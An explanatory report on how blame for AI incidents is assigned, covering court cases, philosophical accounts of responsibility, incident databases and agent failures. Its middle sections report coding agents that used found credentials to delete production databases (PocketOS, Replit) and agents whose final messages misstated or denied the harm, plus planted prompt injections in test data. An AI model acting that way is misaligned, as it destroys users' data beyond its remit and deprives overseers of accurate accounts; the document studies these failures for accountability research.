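# Ambiguous blame in AI incidents and its effect on regulatory response

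## Who can be held responsible when an AI system causes harm

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Several organisations usually help make and run an AI system, so an incident often starts a dispute over which of them is responsible. Public authorities have to take some position on that dispute if they want to investigate, bring a case, order a recall or write new rules.

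In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the same reply, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund within days, and after months of emails took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

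In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure its statement was accurate, and because the statement was misleading and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

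The Air Canada case is a weak test of whether a company can pass blame to a machine, because the airline gave no reasons for its main argument and never produced the contract terms it also relied on. It is more telling that Rivers could decide the claim without learning who had built the chatbot or whether it used a language model. Air Canada had given him no information about the nature of the chatbot.

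### The four parties

A more complex system may involve four parties. The model developer trains the underlying AI model. The integrator builds a product or service on a model someone else trained. The deployer uses the system in its own activities, as Air Canada did, and the user instructs the system or relies on its output, as Moffatt did.

Other writers divide the chain differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses only developer, deployer and user, and its "deployer" is the firm that adapts the model, which is the integrator in the scheme above. These firms shape the model for the settings in which harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, and no one controls the whole chain. The EU AI Act uses "provider", which can cover both developers and integrators, and "deployer". *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues,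 2026), which used the Act's definitions to sort thousands of incidents, points out that a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer.

These are roles, and one company can hold several. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, one of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues discuss. Google had trained the model, built the chatbot and offered it to the public, so there was no other company in the chain to blame. Roles also shift. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a record of discussions that the research body AI Singapore convened among industry, government and academia, Norhashim notes that deployers can increasingly fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) and so take over part of the developer's work.

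The parties also have different interests. Norhashim reports that developers want to sell their models without much liability for what deployers do with them, while deployers want to avoid responsibility for what they cannot control. Users have little control over the system and tend to trust it too much.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and the answer can differ for each. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) build on the legal philosopher Hart to separate causal responsibility, moral responsibility, legal liability and role-responsibility, by which they mean the tasks and duties that come with a position. Their scheme does not cover political accountability, which is the duty of ministers, legislators and agencies to answer to the public for what they allowed or failed to prevent.

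In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber had fitted its own driving software to a Volvo and ran the test itself, so it was the developer, integrator and deployer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that the software misclassified the pedestrian, Uber's autonomous mode had switched off the Volvo's own safety features, and the driver did not brake in time.

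Porter and colleagues assess causal responsibility with a broad test, the NESS condition, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The misclassification, the disabled braking and the inattentive driver can be treated as one such set. Elish reports an expectation that the Volvo would have stopped before it hit anyone if its braking had not been disabled. By the same reasoning, an alert driver or software that recognised a pedestrian would also have prevented the collision. All three were therefore causes, and Uber and its employee were both causally responsible under this test, though courts apply narrower ones.

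On legal liability, the Tempe police chief said within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the driver. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible prosecution for vehicular manslaughter. Moral blame is harder to place. Elish doubts that Uber should have relied on a person to take over, because people are bad at suddenly taking control of a machine they have only been watching. Political accountability would fall on the officials whose rules let the car onto a public road.

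Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks to perform, but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. They observe that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), however, considers an autonomous agent with no identifiable owner, and suggests that states may need ways to hold either the AI or an entity connected with it accountable. This proposal is less useful when the owner is easy to find, as with an airline's chatbot.

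### Missing blame and misplaced blame

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. When many people help to produce an outcome, it becomes difficult to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in a 1996 essay. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) list the essay's four barriers to accountability: many hands, developers dismissing errors as unavoidable bugs, people blaming the computer as though it were a moral actor, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. On Rivers's reading, Air Canada's argument in Moffatt, nearly thirty years after the essay, also blamed the computer.

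Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many people had worked on it, from programmers to executives, that it was hard to tell what any one of them was responsible for. Elish uses the same machine as a case in which blame was placed correctly. By the time the press took up the story, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Both descriptions can be right, because the law can hold a company responsible as a single legal person without settling which of its employees were at fault. AI supply chains make the problem of many hands worse because they consist of separate companies, with no single legal person responsible for the whole chain.

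In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowledge of the relevant facts and a real choice among actions. The manual for an ordinary machine tells the operator what it will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. If a candle burns down the house of the person who lit it, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn weaken this control. The programmer of a neural network cannot read off what it has learned and can only test its behaviour. A system that goes on learning in use must make errors to improve, and its surroundings shape it as much as its maker did. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither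 the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that the traditional concepts cannot bridge.

Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system acts as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her clearest case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control back, and the crew mishandled a stall that should have been simple to correct. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by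 that standard, so only the pilots could be found at fault. American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned only later that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors.

Elish writes about public perception, mainly in the United States, and draws on a handful of accidents. She expects crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of well-publicised events. Still, the idea complicates any account of "unclear" blame, because an incident can seem to have an obvious culprit within a week, as in Tempe, while its causes are still disputed.

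Critics of the responsibility gap argue that human decisions about design and law create it, and that different decisions can close it. Matthias himself concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of their dangers. The critics build on this point, arguing that whoever releases an unpredictable machine fully controls the decision to release it. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, add that investigators can rarely trace everything in aviation or pharmaceuticals either, yet responsibility there still clearly falls on the people who made decisions about design, use and oversight. European legislators have made a choice of this sort. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes how the EU's rules give duties to providers, deployers and human overseers without first settling whether the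 model or a person acted.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener argues that AI harms leave too many people responsible. He discusses a lorry driver who, through bad luck and no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous to shrug off the death, and the parents may demand an explanation from him. Kiener extends this to anyone who caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they took every proper precaution. Such people are answerable for the harm. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, they can include engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. Kiener admits that the argument is not conclusive. It is also of limited use to a regulator, because people who are answerable in this sense owe an explanation but can escape blame by showing due care. A regulator could therefore identify many answerable people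 without finding anyone who broke a rule.

### Where a government needs an answer

Public authorities can hold a party responsible only if they have legal authority over it. Most agencies can act only against the kinds of company their statutes cover, so an aviation regulator may have clear authority over an airline but none over the laboratory that trained the airline's model.

Regulators also need a breach to charge. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm named nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew of a 90% error rate. Killoran and Park compare this with the company's reply that the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. The case was still open when they wrote. If the families are right, the breach is the company's policy of relying on a bad tool. If UnitedHealth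 is right, there may be only many individual judgements, each of which somebody would have to examine separately.

The party that broke a rule may not be the one that can carry out the remedy. Norhashim notes that deployers are often regulated directly, whereas the developer is often best placed to make the change after a systemic failure. An order against one deployer can end one use of a faulty model while the same model keeps running in other products.

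Ambiguous blame can also make it harder for lawmakers to agree on legislation. They do not have to prove who caused a particular incident, but they must choose who will bear a new duty, and every company in the supply chain can cite the incident as evidence that the duty belongs to someone else.

In Moffatt's case, the tribunal had jurisdiction over the claim, the law already recognised the wrong, and the airline could pay, so the first three of these points caused no difficulty. The fourth did not arise.

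Incidents with longer chains have led some writers to claim that unclear blame weakens the regulatory response. Killoran and Park write of AI in clinics, policing and insurance that "no actor is clearly responsible, and nothing changes." Medsker and Virmani (2026) give more of an explanation in *The accountability vacuum*. Finding fault normally means identifying an actor, establishing a duty and connecting its breach to an injury. They argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks without a prompt at each step, make this difficult because no single actor controls every link and the agents act faster than people can intervene. Both are opinion articles that illustrate the claim but do not compare incidents where blame was clear with those where it was not.

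The rival view is that responses are weak because companies lobby against new duties, existing law covers little, and agencies lack staff who understand the technology. Participants in Norhashim's roundtable worried that regulators had too little experience of AI. Medsker and Virmani themselves report that the EU has put off meaningful enforcement of its AI Act to 2027–2028 and has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Confusion over who caused any one incident does not easily explain a delay to a whole body of law. Who is harmed may matter too. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that damage to public information or democratic processes affects everyone, so no single victim can hold a company to account, even when its role is obvious.

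The two explanations are difficult to separate because each proposed cause can produce the other. Where no statute gives a company a duty, there is no breach to find, and blame stays unclear for that reason alone. An agency without engineers also cannot trace a failure that a better-staffed one could. But the explanations differ in one prediction. If unclear blame itself weakens the regulatory response, then among incidents of similar gravity under the same law and agency, those with a clearly responsible party should draw a stronger response.

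## Why the cause of an AI failure is hard to trace

Comparing incidents where blame was clear with those where it was not requires knowing what went wrong in each. That is especially hard to establish with AI agents, in which a language model chooses its own tools and acts on the results. Several organisations supply the parts of an agent, and each keeps its own records.

### The layers that can fail

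*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces agent incidents to three kinds of cause. System factors are choices that companies make in training and design. Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular use, such as the task and the available tools. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. These errors result from the other two causes, so an explanation that stops at the agent's mistake omits whatever a company could have done differently.

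The model developer controls training and holds almost all the evidence about it, but may still be unable to explain a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company tentatively attributed the problem to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The company that offers the product writes and keeps the text, and a deployer can often add its own rules. Ezell and colleagues cite a May 2025 episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt.

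The deployer and outside services share control over an agent's tools and permissions. The deployer chooses which accounts and credentials the agent can reach, but the service that issues a credential determines what its holder can do, so the evidence is split between the deployer's files and the service's request logs. Deployment settings come mostly from the integrator, which writes the code around the model and chooses the defaults, such as whether a person must approve a risky command. These settings can also determine which model is running. Tom's Hardware reports in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* that Anthropic's software had automatically switched the developer to another model before the deletion, which may have contributed to it.

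Users control their own instructions, and the integrator or deployer usually has the conversation log. The last layer is outside content, such as web pages, emails and documents that an agent reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this content. Whoever wrote the content controls it and may change or delete it before an investigator sees it.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how several of these layers affect the damage. They gave six small open-weight models routine database tasks with hidden hazards, on nine database systems, in 9,468 trials. With the systems in their standard configuration, protected data was permanently lost in 0% to 15% of trials depending on the database system, and in 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model. In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy,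 partly because the instructions for one task told it to remove everything outside a list that omitted the copy. Restricting the agents' permissions prevented many deletions of whole tables, but on four systems it left the loss of original records almost unchanged. Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from an instruction that the researchers had planted in the data. The models were much smaller than those in commercial coding agents, and some test settings raised the losses on particular systems, so the percentages are a poor guide to commercial products.

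### Replaying a failure

Investigators of ordinary software can often reproduce a failure by running the program again with the same input. But an AI agent may act differently each time, because its language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software around the model normally picks among them at random. If an agent takes a harmful step one time in ten, an investigator who replays the situation 15 times has about a one in five chance of never seeing it (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21).

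In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents offline as 108 test scenarios and ran each one repeatedly. Nearly all the scenarios had a control version that lacked only the reported cause. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when that cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent.

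In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). The suspected cause was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues tested a rebuilt version of the incident, in which agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. But when they ran it through two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, neither deleted anything in three attempts. An investigator who had tried only those products would have found no sign of the problem.

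The model may also have changed since the incident, so replaying a real incident on a newer model can make it look impossible. A company can update the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The software developer Simon Willison, discussing OpenAI's explanation of the flattery episode, noted that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had been through five major updates since its launch. In 51 of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, none of the five models caused the harm at first, but older or weaker models then reproduced it in 23 of the same scenarios, unchanged.

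Reports also omit details that a faithful replay needs. Some data thefts worked only because the product automatically loaded images in the agent's replies, which sent data to the attacker. The scenarios for these thefts failed until the researchers restored that feature. They never reproduced 12 of the 108. For seven of these, which involved destructive commands or cloud operations, the reports described the harmful command but little of the session before it. The researchers also could not rebuild all of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because part of it depended on flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure.

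The model's reasoning is often missing as well. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) reconstructs the Replit deletion from public sources as four steps: the user's prompt, the model's reasoning, the delete command and the data loss. It labels the reasoning "opaque" because the public record does not include it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is an American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database its customers relied on. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was therefore the model developer, Anysphere the integrator, and PocketOS both the deployer and the user. Railway, which hosted the database and supplied the interface through which the agent deleted it, does not fit any of these roles.

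The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It searched other files and found a Railway token, a key that lets a program give commands to a service. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the agent used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so those were lost too, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy.

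Crane accused Anysphere of advertising safeguards that had not worked, but he blamed Railway more. Railway's interface had deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, and he had not known that a token for managing domains could delete volumes. He put off discussing Anthropic's responsibility until a later post.

Railway broadly agreed on the sequence of events. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab stressed that the request was properly authenticated and that Railway's programming interface had treated it like any other. He conceded that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

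The two accounts conflict over the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, although Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The tokens he lists can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but apart from a login system for third-party apps, none is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. If PocketOS had needed the token for its production environment, a narrower one might still have allowed the deletion.

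Critics argued that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to Information Age. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, he admits one error: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." But he compares PocketOS to a driver who paid for airbags that turned out not to exist. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported finding no public statement from Anysphere or Anthropic.

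Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. Asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it after the event and it is not a record of how the model arrived at the command. The one rule the agent quoted in full forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and the deletion was not a git command.

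Agents' descriptions of their own actions are often wrong. The Replit agent told its user that the database could not be restored, but the platform then restored it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even so, the OECD's machine-written entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to PocketOS to the agent's "autonomous decision". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* names Anysphere and Anthropic as alleged developers and PocketOS as deployer, and mentions Railway's interface only as one of the systems involved.

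### Which party made the difference

Under the but-for test, a party's act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. All four companies involved in the PocketOS deletion meet that test. If PocketOS had not left a powerful token within the agent's reach, the agent could not have deleted the volume. If Railway had delayed the deletion, PocketOS could have undone it. If Cursor had held the command until a person approved it, a developer could have refused. If the model had stopped to ask about the credential, it would not have issued the command.

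The evidence is strongest for Railway. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026), another customer, describes deleting the wrong volume through the same interface eleven days earlier and losing production data. The post does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee confirmed that the 48-hour recovery period did not apply. Evidently, an ordinary mistake in this interface could cause the loss of a database, whether a person or an AI agent made it.

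Whether the deletion can be traced to Anysphere depends on whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without approval, which Crane does not mention. Whether it can be traced to Anthropic depends on what its model is compared with. The deletion would not have happened without any model, but another model might have done the same. Wang and colleagues found that differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between scenarios explained 75%.

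An experiment by Kaya and colleagues more closely resembled the PocketOS case and found a larger effect. They planted an administrator's credential in a database where agents might find it. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it read the credential, and another, Gemma-4-12B, did so in 4 of 34. Based on these results, a different model might have made the PocketOS deletion less likely, but nobody can say that it would have prevented the deletion.

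The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose a contractor had left a second, equally powerful token in another file. Removing either token alone would not have saved the database, because the agent could have used the other. Under the test, neither party caused the deletion, even though it could not have happened unless at least one of them had been careless. The NESS condition described earlier counts both as causes but does not rank them.

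In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome. The degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. If a committee of 11 votes unanimously for a motion, five other members would have to switch before any one member's vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, every member of the majority is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

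The table applies the formula to PocketOS, assuming that each missing precaution would have worked.

| Party | What it did | Degree in the actual case | Degree with a second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its model issued the delete command | 1 (k = 0) | 1 (k = 0) |
| Anysphere | Cursor ran the command without stopping it | 1 (k = 0) | 1 (k = 0) |
| PocketOS | It left a powerful token within reach | 1 (k = 0) | 1/2 (k = 1) |
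| Railway | Its interface deleted the volume immediately | 1 (k = 0) | 1 (k = 0) |
| Contractor (hypothetical) | It left the second token | none | 1/2 (k = 1) |

In the actual case, the formula gives every party the same degree of responsibility, 1, because any one of them could have prevented the harm. The degrees add up to 4, so a court could not use them as percentages to divide damages. With the second token, PocketOS's degree falls by half only because someone else was also careless. If PocketOS had left both tokens itself, each token would score 1/2 but the company's conduct as a whole would score 1, so the result depends on how the analyst divides up the events.

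A party can also have a large causal share without being at fault. Whoever gave the agent its routine task did nothing wrong but still scores 1, because the deletion would not have happened without the task. Fault depends on what a party knew, what care it owed to others and how easily it could have taken precautions. Chockler and Halpern treat blame as a separate quantity that depends on what the party believed when it acted. On that measure, Crane's ignorance of the token's powers counts in his favour. Railway's documentation warned that the delete command was permanent, but the company also knew that its website gave customers a second chance.

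### Finding the responsible step automatically

A long agent session may contain hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the one that went wrong. The simplest method is to have a language model read the record and name the cause. Wang and colleagues had models assign a root cause to each incident from a summary of the reports. When another model relabelled 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same root cause in 55. This agreement does not show that the labels are correct. When a report named several causes, the models were instructed to choose the one closest to the agent's decision, which biases the results towards blaming the agent rather than the companies that set up its environment.

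For their second method, the researchers took 208 sessions in which a model had caused harm, rewound each one to just before the damage began, and had the same model decide again five times. They then repeated this with one change at a time, such as adding a warning about the hazard, repeating the user's rule or removing third-party text. A change counted as evidence of a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

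This method found at least one cause in 118 of the 208 sessions, or 57%, and more than one in 62 of those 118. The two most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step and that the agent had never seen the hazard. In another 42 sessions no change was enough, even though the agent had seen the hazard, and 14 were slips that the model seldom repeated.

Rerunning an AI session with a suspected cause changed gives better evidence than reading the transcript, because it tests whether that cause made a difference. But it requires a complete record of the session and access to the same model, which an outside investigator may not have. Even when a rerun identifies the input that mattered, it doesn't identify the company responsible for that input. If an agent never saw that a database was live, for example, the deployer may have labelled the database badly, or the integrator's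 software may have failed to pass the label on.

### Who keeps the records

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that investigators need. Activity logs record what the agent received and did, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. System documentation and access to the system show how the companies built and configured the agent. Information about tools shows what the agent could do and what went wrong when it tried. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include some of this material, and that developers and deployers keep more for investigators who ask. Public incident databases rarely have it, because companies submit information voluntarily and often consider it sensitive.

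*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds organisational records, such as who approved a change and which risks the company had accepted, to the evidence needed to trace a failure. Existing laws and standards mostly make developers, providers and deployers responsible for monitoring, but each sees only some of the signs of a problem. A deployer, for example, may not be able to see everything a user has given the model. Keeping fuller logs would help investigators but would also store more of users' private information.

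The records needed to trace an AI failure can be scattered across several companies, as in the PocketOS case. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which proposes a method for reconstructing AI-related losses, grades the public evidence on the deletion E2. It would raise the grade to E3 if PocketOS had kept linked records of the prompts, the agent's plan, its commands, the credentials, the infrastructure, the backups, the timeline and the losses. PocketOS could document its own losses and the file that held the token. Anysphere is the company most likely to have the agent's plan and commands, and Railway the infrastructure and backup records. Only Anthropic could explain how it trained the model.

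The same gaps appear across hundreds of cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public disclosures involving AI agents and similar systems, and flagged 113 of them because the AI's causal role was debatable. It excluded tool privileges (how much power an agent's credentials gave it) from its analysis because too few sources reported them. That information was central to the dispute between Crane and Railway in the PocketOS case.

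## What incident databases record about who was responsible

The Agent Incident Registry covers only agents and similar systems. Three larger public databases collect AI incidents of every kind, so they are better suited to testing whether incidents with a clearly responsible party draw a stronger response. All three take most of their cases from the news, which limits what researchers can learn from them about fault.

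### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) went online in November 2020 and relies on people to find and sort its cases. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. The founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where shared records of past accidents have helped the industry avoid repeating them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the database's size at more than 750 incidents. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,256 incidents and 6,163 reports as of November 2025. Incident numbers have since reached at least 1469, the PocketOS entry.

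The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM then detects AI incidents in this material. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository accepts submissions from the public and also covers automated systems that may not use AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analysed copies of both databases, with 7,027 entries from AIM and 1,478 from AIAAIC.

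AIM is larger partly because it contains duplicates. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched it for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and stories that described a pattern rather than a particular event.

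The databases also define incidents differently. The table compares their definitions, which Sidhu and colleagues collected, and the information each database records.

| Database | What counts as an incident | What an entry records about parties and cause |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | Alleged developer, alleged deployer, harmed parties and implicated systems; causes for some incidents only |
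| OECD AIM | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment (AIM lists hazards as well) | Harms, industry, properties of the model, its task and any mitigation |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public, amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm | Developer, deployer, system, purpose, consequences and responses |

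None of these definitions requires the AI system, or the company behind it, to have been at fault. An entry in AIID needs only a plausible argument that harm occurred and that an AI system was involved. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" can cover events in which the system played a minor part.

### Alleged developers and deployers

The AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide* defines a developer as whoever "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology. This includes both the model developer and the integrator, which is why the PocketOS entry lists Anthropic and Anysphere together. The guide defines a deployer as whoever "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system, which covers both an airline that runs a chatbot and a fraudster who clones someone's voice.

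The word "alleged" matters because the editors work from published accounts and do not examine logs, question engineers or decide between conflicting versions of events. If a newspaper repeats a customer's accusation, the accused company can appear in the entry. Ten more newspapers repeating it would add ten reports but no evidence. The list of names also does not show how much each company contributed to the incident.

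Even the number of reports is a poor guide to how much attention an incident received. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that one prolific submitter stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The paper also notes that the Tempe crash was unusual because official investigators published detailed reports. A later study identified 24 separate sources of risk in the material on that crash. Most entries lack comparable documentation.

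AIID holds some information about causes. It hosts several classification schemes, one of which labels a technical cause as "known" or "potential", but Sidhu and colleagues found nobody had applied any scheme to the whole database. MIT's *Incident view*, a website built on AIID, lists possible causes for each incident. A language model produces the list from the original reports, so the list can include suggested explanations but not facts the journalists never had.

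### Inferring how often developers were to blame

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues combined AIID's reports with a survey. They first used a language model to pick out the incidents that happened at work, and it found 286 among the 1,256. They could match 214 of these to a list of occupational tasks, such as gathering legal research or analysing employment records. One incident can involve several tasks, so the 214 incidents contained 482 task occurrences.

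The survey covered 202 workers who knew the tasks well and 197 developers in the United States with AI expertise. Both groups rated what an AI system should be like for each task, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as imaginative or practical. For each task occurrence, the researchers then used the language model to assess from news coverage whether the system had shown the trait workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if it had shown the opposite one. They treated the mismatch as a cause if the system had shown the unwanted trait and the incident would not have happened with the opposite one.

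The researchers found such a mismatch in 378 task occurrences across 179 of the 214 incidents. They attributed an occurrence to developers if the surveyed developers had preferred the trait that workers did not want, and to other causes if developers and workers had wanted the same thing. This rule assigned 293 occurrences to developers and 85 to other causes. The paper gives the developers' share as 73.6%, although 293 out of 378 is 77.5%. The share was 79% in human resources and 44% in customer service.

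These figures are weak evidence about fault in any particular incident, because the surveyed developers had not built the systems that failed. Their answers indicate what people in their profession tend to prefer, and the researchers inferred from this what the actual builders had probably done. The survey also cannot separate the responsibility of different parties in a supply chain. For example, the software Amazon used to manage its Flex delivery drivers penalised them for delays caused by traffic and weather, and some wrongly lost their work. The researchers trace this to a design that favoured speed over explanation, but Amazon also chose to manage drivers this way. The researchers acknowledge that developers' choices reflect their employers' priorities, and that a hypothetical question about news coverage cannot establish causation as an experiment would.

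The study also differs from the courts on who or what was at fault when legal software invents cases, one of the most common failures it found. It describes the system as being imaginative when lawyers needed it to be practical, whereas courts have held the lawyers responsible. Popchanovska and colleagues examined five database entries about made-up citations, and in every one a court had acted against the lawyers. A federal judge in New York fined two attorneys and their firm $5,000, and two law firms in California had to pay $31,000 to the other side. None of the five entries reports any restriction on the AI tool. The software may well have been badly designed for legal work, but the judges had authority over the lawyers in front of them, who had a duty to check what they filed.

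### Responses with and without a known party

Richards and colleagues studied what happened after incidents by analysing all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that AIID held in March 2025. In almost 45% of the incidents, the same organisation was both developer and deployer, and large technology companies were involved in about two-thirds of these. In 9.4% of the incidents, neither the developer nor the deployer was known. About 80% of these involved deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate real people.

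Since 2023, AIID's editors have also tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. They intended the tag for public statements from the developers and deployers allegedly responsible. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the reports met the database's definition. Two of the five were Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and Google's statement after its Gemini model generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The other 158 contained comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from companies, or the reactions of victims, parents and politicians.

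Incidents with no known developer or deployer were more likely to have a tagged response than those where a single organisation was both. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a response, and about 14 of roughly 90 had one. Single-organisation incidents made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response, and about 16 of roughly 430 had one.

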